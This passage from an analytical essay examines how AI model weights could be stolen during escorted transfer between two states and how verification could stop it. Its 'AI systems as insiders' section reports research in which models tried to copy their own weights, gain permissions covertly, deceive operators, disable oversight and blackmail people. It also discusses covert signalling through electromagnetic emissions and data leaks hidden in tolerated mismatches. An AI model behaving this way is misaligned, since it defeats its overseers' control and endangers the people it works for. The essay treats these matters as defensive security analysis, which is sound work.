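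The three risks are unlikely to be independent, since one intelligence service might be working on all three stages. But this hardly affects the conclusion, because with the original figures the overall risk must be between 10% and 17% however the stages are related, and perfect transport can't reduce it by more than two percentage points.

Transport would account for most of the risk if both sites were much safer. If the risk were 0.5% at each site and 2% on the road, the overall risk would be 3%, and perfectly secure transport would lower it to 1%. A developer whose sites are close to SL5 therefore has good reason to spend heavily on escorts.

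Frequent journeys can also make the road the weakest stage. If the site risks cover a whole year and each journey carries a 2% risk, the cumulative risk on the road exceeds the training site's risk at the sixth journey, when it reaches 11%. With weekly journeys, it reaches 65% over the year. The road would also become the weakest stage if the key travelled with the drive, because a thief would then not need the help of any key holders.

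RAND warns that extra investment against one class of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Because escorts are visible and easy to count, a ministry might add two more to the convoy when the same money would do more good at the training site.

### What a second person adds

If 1% of staff are corrupt and pairs form at random, the chance that both members of a pair are corrupt is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

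If one person in 100 is corrupt and people are paired at random, both members of a pair will be corrupt in about 1 case in 10,000. But about one pair in 50 has one corrupt member, and the two-person rule then depends on the honest one noticing. If honest partners miss one theft in ten, these mixed pairs allow a theft in about 1 case in 500, twenty times as often as wholly corrupt pairs do. Training people to recognise a wrong action, and giving them a clear view of it, may therefore do more good than further checks for collusion.

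Corrupt colleagues also get more than one chance to work together. If a site has 200 staff, exactly two of them corrupt, and draws ten pairs at random every working day, the chance that any particular pair consists of those two is 1 in 19,900. Over 220 working days, there is about a 10% chance that they will share at least one shift. If staff can swap shifts, the two can arrange to be paired.

**Recruitment.** An intelligence service doesn't choose people at random. Once it has recruited one employee, it can ask who the usual partner is, what that person owes and whom they love. RAND's list also includes placing candidates, so a service could put forward two applicants who appear to be strangers. Suppose that recruiting one member of a pair raises the chance that the other is corrupt from 1% to 20%. The risk becomes

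0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

Lohn notes that China has used funding schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program to attract AI researchers, and has used coercion in Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to force people living abroad to return. Both aimed to bring people to China, but an intelligence service could use the same offers and threats to get help from someone who stays in their job.

Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorisation particularly important because private companies have limited means of vetting people. That is reasonable, but poor vetting makes the second person's approval less reliable too. If the same questionnaire fails to detect the same kind of agent twice, the two approvals are not independent.

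Pairing escorts from rival states removes much of this dependence. The two have different employers and vetting records, and each would earn credit at home for exposing the other. A criminal group or a third country would have to recruit someone in each service and then arrange for the two to travel together. Escorts who became friends over many journeys could still collude, which is another reason to draw the pairs by lot.

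Mixed pairs offer little protection in rooms that only one state's staff enter. Before the formal preparation of the drive, State A's researchers use the readable weights every day without State B's inspectors present. The second person in the room is a colleague, perhaps a friend, with the same manager and the same worries about pay. Each state also divides its key shares among its holders in private, so the other state can't judge how carefully this is done.

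State A is unlikely to let State B's inspectors into its research offices, where they could learn how it trains models. A workable compromise would be to require one person from each state to be present whenever a storage device enters or leaves a room with readable weights. Inspectors would see little of the research but would be there when someone could carry a copy out, though they would still miss a device that staff never declared.

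### The Google case

The best-documented case of an employee stealing AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he moved confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. They did not include model weights, and the theft did not involve an escorted shipment.

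Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors counted more than 500 files at trial. During the same period, a young Chinese technology company offered Ding the position of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company he founded. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his identity card several times at Google to make him appear to be at work.

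In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Many accounts still give that verdict, but in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

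Ding took documents, and even thousands of pages take up far less space than a frontier model's weights, so the case doesn't show that an employee could take 2 TB of weights as easily. An air-gapped network with a tight cap on outgoing data would have blocked the route he used.

The case shows how long an insider can continue without much skill. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet the transfers went on for almost a year. The deception with the identity card shows the risk of relying on an access log, which records the card but not who is carrying it. A two-person rule would have made that deception harder, because a partner would have noticed a stranger.

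An insider-threat programme should find facts like Ding's business in China. Thiergart and colleagues restrict second jobs and require staff to report foreign contacts, but someone planning a theft may report neither. The NIST guidance that they build on recommends combining technical monitoring with personnel records, because grievances and conflicts with colleagues often precede insider crimes, but it also warns about privacy. The draft does not settle how far companies can monitor staff in states with strict privacy laws, including California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters.

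Ding's sentence may not deter many people. Chhabria found the standard range of zero to six months too low for what Ding had done, but still imposed less than a year. Under the reasoning used to overturn the espionage convictions, an employee who sells secrets to a private company might escape an espionage charge even if a government eventually receives them. A court can't recover copied weights, so the two states should value punishment mainly for deterring future insiders.

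### Exposure on other people's machines

When a developer delivers a model to a customer, employees whom the developer has never met gain access to the weights. In early 2024, the French AI company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that press reports described as close to GPT-4 in performance. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. RAND cites the leak in its count of leading models that leaked irreversibly.

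An escort could not have prevented this leak, because Mistral had deliberately given the customer access. The case also shows that a leak can cause trouble even when the model is older and the copy is of reduced quality.

The running example has the same difficulty after the weights are loaded. State B's data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers and technicians who replace failed parts, and many of them may work for contractors. None of them needs to read the weights, but some need to open the cabinets that hold the machines, and the weights must be unencrypted inside the chips while the model runs.

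RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production. The hardware has improved since then, but a technician with permission to open the machine might still be able to carry out the attacks described earlier on protected memory.

The SL5 draft also requires escorts for vendors inside protected areas and a log of everything the vendors do. Within the shielded rooms, the machines that process the weights sit in their own shielded cabinets. A sensible addition for the two states would be to keep every part a technician removes and destroy it under joint supervision, instead of returning it to the supplier for repair.

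An insider at the deployment site may not need the weights, because a second model can be trained on the first one's answers. RAND lists this method, called distillation, as a separate theft route. The copy is usually imperfect but may still be useful. Lohn notes that Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused China of training models on their outputs. RAND would limit how many requests one account can make, which helps only if operators can't create accounts or bypass the log. The states should therefore count requests with equipment that both trust, separately from the operator's records.

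### AI systems as insiders

Developers increasingly give AI systems access that they once gave only to employees. An AI system may write the program that encrypts the drive, review the key service's code or search the logs for signs of theft. Thiergart and colleagues see "a distinct form of insider threat" in models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out. Their draft has no measures specifically for this threat, but they expect defences against states to cover much of it and say later versions will probably address it more directly.

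The fullest case for treating AI systems as insiders is *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. It defines insiders by their authorised access and their capacity to damage national security, intentionally or not. AI models now have such access because they run on classified US military networks. In research settings, models have also tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, covertly gain extra permissions, deceive their operators and disable oversight.

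Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo Research also has a business interest in the subject, since it tests models for such behaviour. Their point about existing rules is still hard to dispute, because most insider-threat programmes define an insider as a person. A security office may therefore have no procedure for suspending a model's access or investigating what it did. SecureWorld reports that CISA's revised guide has begun to take AI agents into account.

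Their claim that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one is too strong for transport. A model can't pick up a drive or walk through a vestibule. If the port on the enclave is physically disabled between transfers, a model would need a person's help to leave by that route. It might get that help through deception or blackmail, and Pistillo and colleagues include blackmail among the behaviours researchers have observed. The two-person rule helps here because the model would have to influence both people.

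The two-person rule gives much less protection if AI systems replace the people. One employee's corruption may be unrelated to the other's, but two copies of a model share the same weights and are likely to fail on the same input. If a model has a 1% chance of approving a harmful program and a second copy always reaches the same decision, the chance that both approve it is still 1%. Using a model from another developer would help, although models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. At least two people should approve each step of a weight transfer, whatever the software recommends.

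AI systems can also try many more approaches than a human insider could. Lohn warns that layered computer defences work less well against an AI attacker that probes continually and learns where the gaps are. That strengthens the case for the hardware cap on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues note that an advanced model might get around network controls by varying a machine's electromagnetic emissions to send messages. Their shielded cabinets would weaken such signals, and a receiver would still have to be nearby.

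Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will operate, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail. For an escorted transfer, the states could add a simpler rule that bars the model on the drive, and any model derived from it, from any part in writing, reviewing or running the software that encrypts the weights, releases the key or checks the logs. The encryption program is short enough for people from both states to read in full.

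## Theft by a government's covert project

If the host state is the thief, it controls the police, whom an employer would normally call about a theft by staff. It also controls the officials who license the building and many of the guards, and it can order its citizens on the staff to help and to keep quiet. In the running example, State B could use all of these powers at the deployment site to get a copy of the weights for a covert project.

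### When the host gives the orders

Most safeguards against insiders depend on people deciding separately whether to cheat, as does the earlier figure of 1 in 10,000 for a wholly corrupt pair. An order from the state can make all of State B's guards cheat at once, so having more than one of them adds no protection. Only State A's inspectors still provide an independent check, so staffing levels in the agreement should count only them.

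State B can also time the theft for a gap in monitoring. A fire alarm clears the room, a power cut stops the cameras, or a delayed visa leaves one inspector covering two shifts. Each of these could have an innocent cause. A sensible evacuation rule would require staff to cut power to the machines before the inspectors leave, which erases the chips' memory. State B would then need State A's key share to restart the model, so it would gain little from a false alarm.

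A state that no longer cares about the agreement can expel the inspectors and seize the machines while they are running. The machines could be set to erase their memory whenever a regular signal from State A's equipment stops. A thief reading at 2 GB/s could copy 1.2 TB, or 60% of the model, if the machines waited ten minutes before erasing, and 6% if they waited one minute. But with the shorter wait, a damaged cable could switch off a model that State B's hospitals rely on, and State A would gain the same leverage that a daily renewable permission would give it.

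State A has an easier way to get the weights, because its developer could have set aside a copy before the first inspector arrived. State B could then only look for the machines running that copy.

### A few monitored places

From outside the building, it is hard to tell a secretly running model from other computer work. Scher and Thiergart therefore argue that keeping the weights in a few monitored places may be the best way to know where a model runs. This works only if the security holds against the host state and the partner can check it.

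Ordinary data-centre security doesn't protect State A against theft by State B, because the guards watch for outsiders and take orders from the owner. State A needs alarms that also report to its own capital, and cabinets that State B's technicians can't open alone. To check these safeguards, its inspectors have to learn where the alarms and cameras are, and State A's intelligence service could use that knowledge to plan its own theft. The states could reduce this risk by giving State A a say only over the security immediately around the machines and leaving State B in charge of the rest of the building.

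Each additional site adds risk. If each site has a 5% chance of an undetected theft in a year, the chance of at least one such theft is about 10% across two sites and 40% across ten.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, an unusually detailed scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, it proposes delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

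Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A*, though he speaks only for himself. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones. They would then move almost all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which each side's auditors could inspect in the other's territory. The equipment for monitoring these sites does not exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to prepare.

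Counting chips is feasible partly because only a few companies design and manufacture them. Most existing chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and the governments could trace many of the others through the manufacturers' customer records. Alexander reports the project's estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.

The plan protects weights much as the SL5 draft does. Alexander describes network connections so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards who search people for USB drives. For the example's 2 TB model, a transfer time of 20 years implies a cap of about 25 kbit/s, enough for 16 simultaneous conversations. Yet the plan also expects businesses around the world to use these models. A larger model would allow a faster connection, but even a 100 TB model, which would take 25 years to send at 1 Mbit/s, could support only about 600 conversations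 at that speed. A whitesite that serves the public would therefore need to check the content of its outgoing data as well as limit its speed.

Plan A would also give other countries access to the models and data centres on their own territory. Finished weights would then have to move between whitesites, and a connection slow enough to prevent theft would also be too slow to deliver them. Alexander does not describe how the weights would travel. Carrying them on a storage drive under escort would fit the plan, but the guards who search for USB drives would have to make an exception for it.

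**Doubts within the project.** *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project, lists as an open question whether governments could tell early on if weight theft is preventable. In the scenario, the participating governments quickly become confident in their precautions and resume building more powerful models in January 2030. According to the post, that date could slip without ruining the plan, but the plan depends to some extent on the governments eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. Members of the group also had different intuitions about covert projects, and they describe their modelling as a best guess.

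A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the scenario's estimate that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. The scenario's conclusion is that no government would find such a project worthwhile. The reader objects that China might sign mainly to slow America down and run a covert project as a bonus.

Even without that motive, a 10% chance of success may be enough to tempt a government. If it would be caught in the other 90% of cases, the project would be worth attempting whenever the gain from success was more than nine times the loss from being caught. A government that expected decisive military superiority might well accept those odds. Deterrence therefore depends on the penalty for being caught cheating, which has to be one that the other state would really impose.

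*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the full text of an example treaty to delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely. MIRI acknowledges that verification might leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. The treaty would result in fewer new models, and so fewer drives to escort, but existing weights would become more tempting to steal because nobody could legally train anything much better.

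Some copies may be impossible for any agreement to cover. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. A 2 TB model needs servers, but State B could use it to train a smaller one that fits in a drone. State A's inspectors would be unlikely to get permission to examine the drone.

### Recording and re-running the traffic

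Designs for verifying AI agreements combine several layers, so that one can catch what another misses. Some layers rely on people, and some use security features built into the chips. Others use separate devices, such as network taps that copy data passing through a cable or sensors that measure electricity use.

Cankaya's design for states with little trust in each other centres on taps. It treats each group of AI machines as an island and requires an explanation for everything that enters or leaves. Applied to State B's site, it would work roughly like this:

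1. **Record.** Taps on every cable at the boundary copy all the traffic.
2. **Commit.** State A receives signed hashes of the records, while the readable records stay at the site.
3. **Choose.** State A later picks some of the records at random.
4. **Re-run.** State B enters those records into an isolated machine at the site, which repeats the calculations with the declared model.
5. **Report.** Only a result in an agreed form leaves the building, such as "match" or "mismatch".

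The hashes keep State B from altering a record afterwards, and State A never reads the users' requests. As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains, State A has to rely on the isolated machine to report accurately, and State B on it to reveal nothing else. Repeated calculations and cross-checks are meant to let both states rely on the machine without needing a chip that they both trust.

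Cankaya's rules forbid confidential data from leaving the monitored site, even when encrypted. A carrier drive breaks that rule by design, so each drive needs its own approval and record entry, as with the cap on outgoing data.

Checking a tiny sample of answers is enough to catch a large theft. If State B disguises the weights as ordinary answers of 2,000 bytes each, it needs a billion false answers to send 2 TB. If State A re-runs one answer in 100 million, it will check about ten of the false ones on average, and the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 22,000. For a copy compressed to 500 GB, the average falls to 2.5 and the chance of missing them all rises to 8%. Checking ten times as many answers would make that chance negligible.

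However, even machines that haven't been tampered with sometimes get different results from the same calculation, and a thief can hide data in the mismatches that inspectors tolerate. If they tolerate one mismatched token in 1,000, as assumed earlier, the choice of which token to change conveys about 10 bits. A site that produces 3,000 tokens a second could then leak 30 bits a second, so stealing 2 TB would take about 17,000 years. A public service that produces ten million tokens a second could leak 100 kbit/s, which equals the lowest cap considered earlier and would be enough to leak the whole model in five years. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of this capacity, though it would slow them somewhat.

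The isolated machine could leak too. As with the sensors on the container, small secrets are at greater risk than the weights. If physical shielding limited hidden signals to 1 kbit/s, a 1 MB description of the developer's training methods would take a little over two hours to leak. The decryption key for the carrier drive is far smaller, so the machine should never hold it.

Taps also monitor only the cables they are attached to. State B could have a technician connect a storage device inside a cabinet, or use storage already there. One proposed remedy is to wipe every machine's memory regularly and prove that the wipe was complete. In an initial test by Amodo Design, an engineering company, this took about a day for one rack of machines and seems to have left more than 100 TB unwiped, enough for 50 copies of the example model. Keeping storage drives out of the racks would remove most of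 that unwiped space, and State A's inspectors could then treat any drive they found there as a violation.

Cankaya presents the system as a design for others to criticise before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. The system also has trouble with models trained in several data centres at once. According to a reply in the discussion under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, this case is tricky because the traffic between the sites is so heavy and the links are hard to secure. The running example avoids this difficulty because the model is finished before it travels.

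### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

A host state can tamper with sensors in its own building, but it needs people to do it, and some of them may talk. If each person who knows about a theft independently has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 10% with five people, 64% with 50 and almost 100% with 500.

By these figures, a small project has the advantage. Five people might be enough to copy the weights and run them on two servers, while a project with thousands of hidden chips needs buyers, builders, electricians and engineers. The 2% is only a guess, and it could be far lower in a country that imprisons people for talking to foreigners.

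A whistleblower needs a way to reach State A without going through State B's officials, and some reason to expect to be safe afterwards. The agreement could guarantee every employee at the site a private conversation with State A's inspectors twice a year, so that asking for one would not attract attention. It could also offer asylum to the employee and their family. State B would object, correctly, that State A could use these conversations to recruit spies.

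Even a formal right to interviews may achieve little. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, inside or outside Iraq, but the first scientists they asked would speak only with an Iraqi official present. Inspectors can still learn something from a refusal, especially if people in similar jobs at other sites agree to talk.

The AI Futures Project wants faster progress on reliable lie detectors and on AI auditors that examine secret records and disclose only whether they found a violation. Either would change the problem considerably. The group acknowledges lie detectors' drawbacks and wants them developed openly so that no single government controls them.

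### What a hidden project could do with a copy

Even if a theft succeeds, the covert project still needs chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising things for states to verify, because frontier AI requires it. Governments could control the movement of chips, change their design, or both.

The example model would fit on two standard servers, each with eight 192 GB GPUs. Together the servers have 3,072 GB of memory, which leaves about 1 TB for the model's working data. One copy can therefore run in a cupboard with good cooling and less than 30 kilowatts of electricity.

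If the world has ten million such chips and the states fail to track 1.5% of them, the share in Alexander's summary, the 150,000 untracked chips would be enough for about 9,000 copies of the stolen model. At 0.1%, the optimistic end of the estimates for Plan A, there would still be enough for 625 copies. To rule out even one copy, the states would have to track more than 99.9998% of all chips.

A covert project could also try to train its own model. Training a model like the example takes about 10²⁶ operations, on the earlier assumptions. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the options look like this:

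| Untracked share of ten million chips | Hidden chips | Copies of the stolen model | Time to train a similar one from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016% | 16 | 1 | About 500 years |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 625 | About 290 days |
| 1.5% | 150,000 | 9,375 | 19 days |

Stolen weights are thus most valuable to a small project, which could never train the model itself. A project with 150,000 chips would save less than three weeks of computing, though it also would not have to find the right data and methods. If the model had taken 100 times as much computing to train, the same project would save more than five years.

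A covert project that stole model weights would still have few chips for running or improving the model. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, would proceed six times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. The monitored projects together would have 66 times as many chips as a covert project with 1.5% of the total. Extending the estimate that far is a stretch, but it gives a slowdown of about 26 times, with a range of 10 to 44. This roughly matches Alexander's account, in which the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

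In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has the equivalent of 500,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, or 0.25% of the about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Even that small share could run more than 15,000 copies of the example model, at 32 H100s per copy.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks what would happen if both governments learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Each could then secretly run it on a modest number of chips, and the agreement would hold only if both were afraid to try. Alexander expects ordinary progress in chips and algorithms to cause the same problem within a few decades, which is one reason the plan has an end date.

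An agreement should count chips' memory as well as their computing power. Suppose it exempted any group of chips with less computing power than 16 H100s. NVIDIA's H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, has 96 GB of memory, more than the standard H100. Three servers with a total of 24 H20s could hold the example model but would be exempt, because they have less computing power than four H100s.

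### Finding the missing chips

Satellites can help find the largest data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with the companies' announcements. The images sometimes differed from the official timelines, so they provide a useful independent check. A covert project that put 150,000 chips in one place would need about 270 megawatts and might well appear in such images, but a project that ran on two servers in an office basement would not.

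Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Governments would have to find smaller groups of chips through sales records and visits. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections could begin immediately, while chips that prove their location remotely need more technology. Rodriguez and Cox's interview summary puts the cost of the first verification hardware at several billion dollars, which would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

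Smugglers have already found ways to deceive inspectors. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee cites interviews by The Information, a news outlet, with members of eight networks that smuggled H100s. Each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 chips, enough to run 100 copies of the example model. When smugglers learned of a coming inspection, some copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Inspectors who only read labels would have found nothing missing. Inspectors need to arrive unannounced and verify each chip's identity electronically, although a state with a good laboratory might fake the electronic identity as well.

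A country that steals weights could run them on chips in another country. In 2025, the four Chinese engineers mentioned earlier carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia, trained a model on rented servers with NVIDIA chips, and took its parameters home. TechRadar's figures imply that they carried 80 TB on each of 60 drives, while other press accounts give 80 TB as the total. The lower figure is more plausible because the largest conventional hard drives on sale at the time held less than 40 TB.

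The engineers in that case were working for the company that wanted the model, so nobody stole it. But their drives, which could have held dozens of copies of the example model, crossed two borders in ordinary luggage. State B's covert project could send stolen weights the same way to a rented data centre in a third country that had not joined the agreement. State A's inspectors could then search every building in State B and never find the machines. This is a good argument for Plan A's offer to let other countries share in the benefits if they follow the rules.

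### Where the US–China talks stand

As of October 2026, the United States and China are talking about AI but have announced no joint custody of weights. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had not yet issued a matching statement.

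Advice on the talks varied that summer. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. They would exclude export controls and access to American models, which would rule out most of what dual-nation custody requires. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) similarly favoured "AI safety in parallel".

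The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, was more ambitious. It wanted the two governments to use the dialogue to write guidelines for managing rapid AI advances and to prepare ways of verifying them. It cited a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

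In September, after another Trump–Xi summit, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

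An incident channel could be useful for escorted transport, since the duty officers in the two capitals need a reliable way to reach each other. But such a channel is a long way from shared keys and foreign inspectors in a data centre. Rodriguez and Cox report that even Plan A puts the chance of its plan, or something like it, happening at only 5% to 20%.

The two governments could still try out the procedure without a treaty. They could escort a drive holding an open-weight model to a monitored site and run the model there for a few months. Losing the copy would do no harm, because anyone can already download the model. Each host could even order its own guards and technicians to try to steal the weights, which neither state would permit with a secret model.
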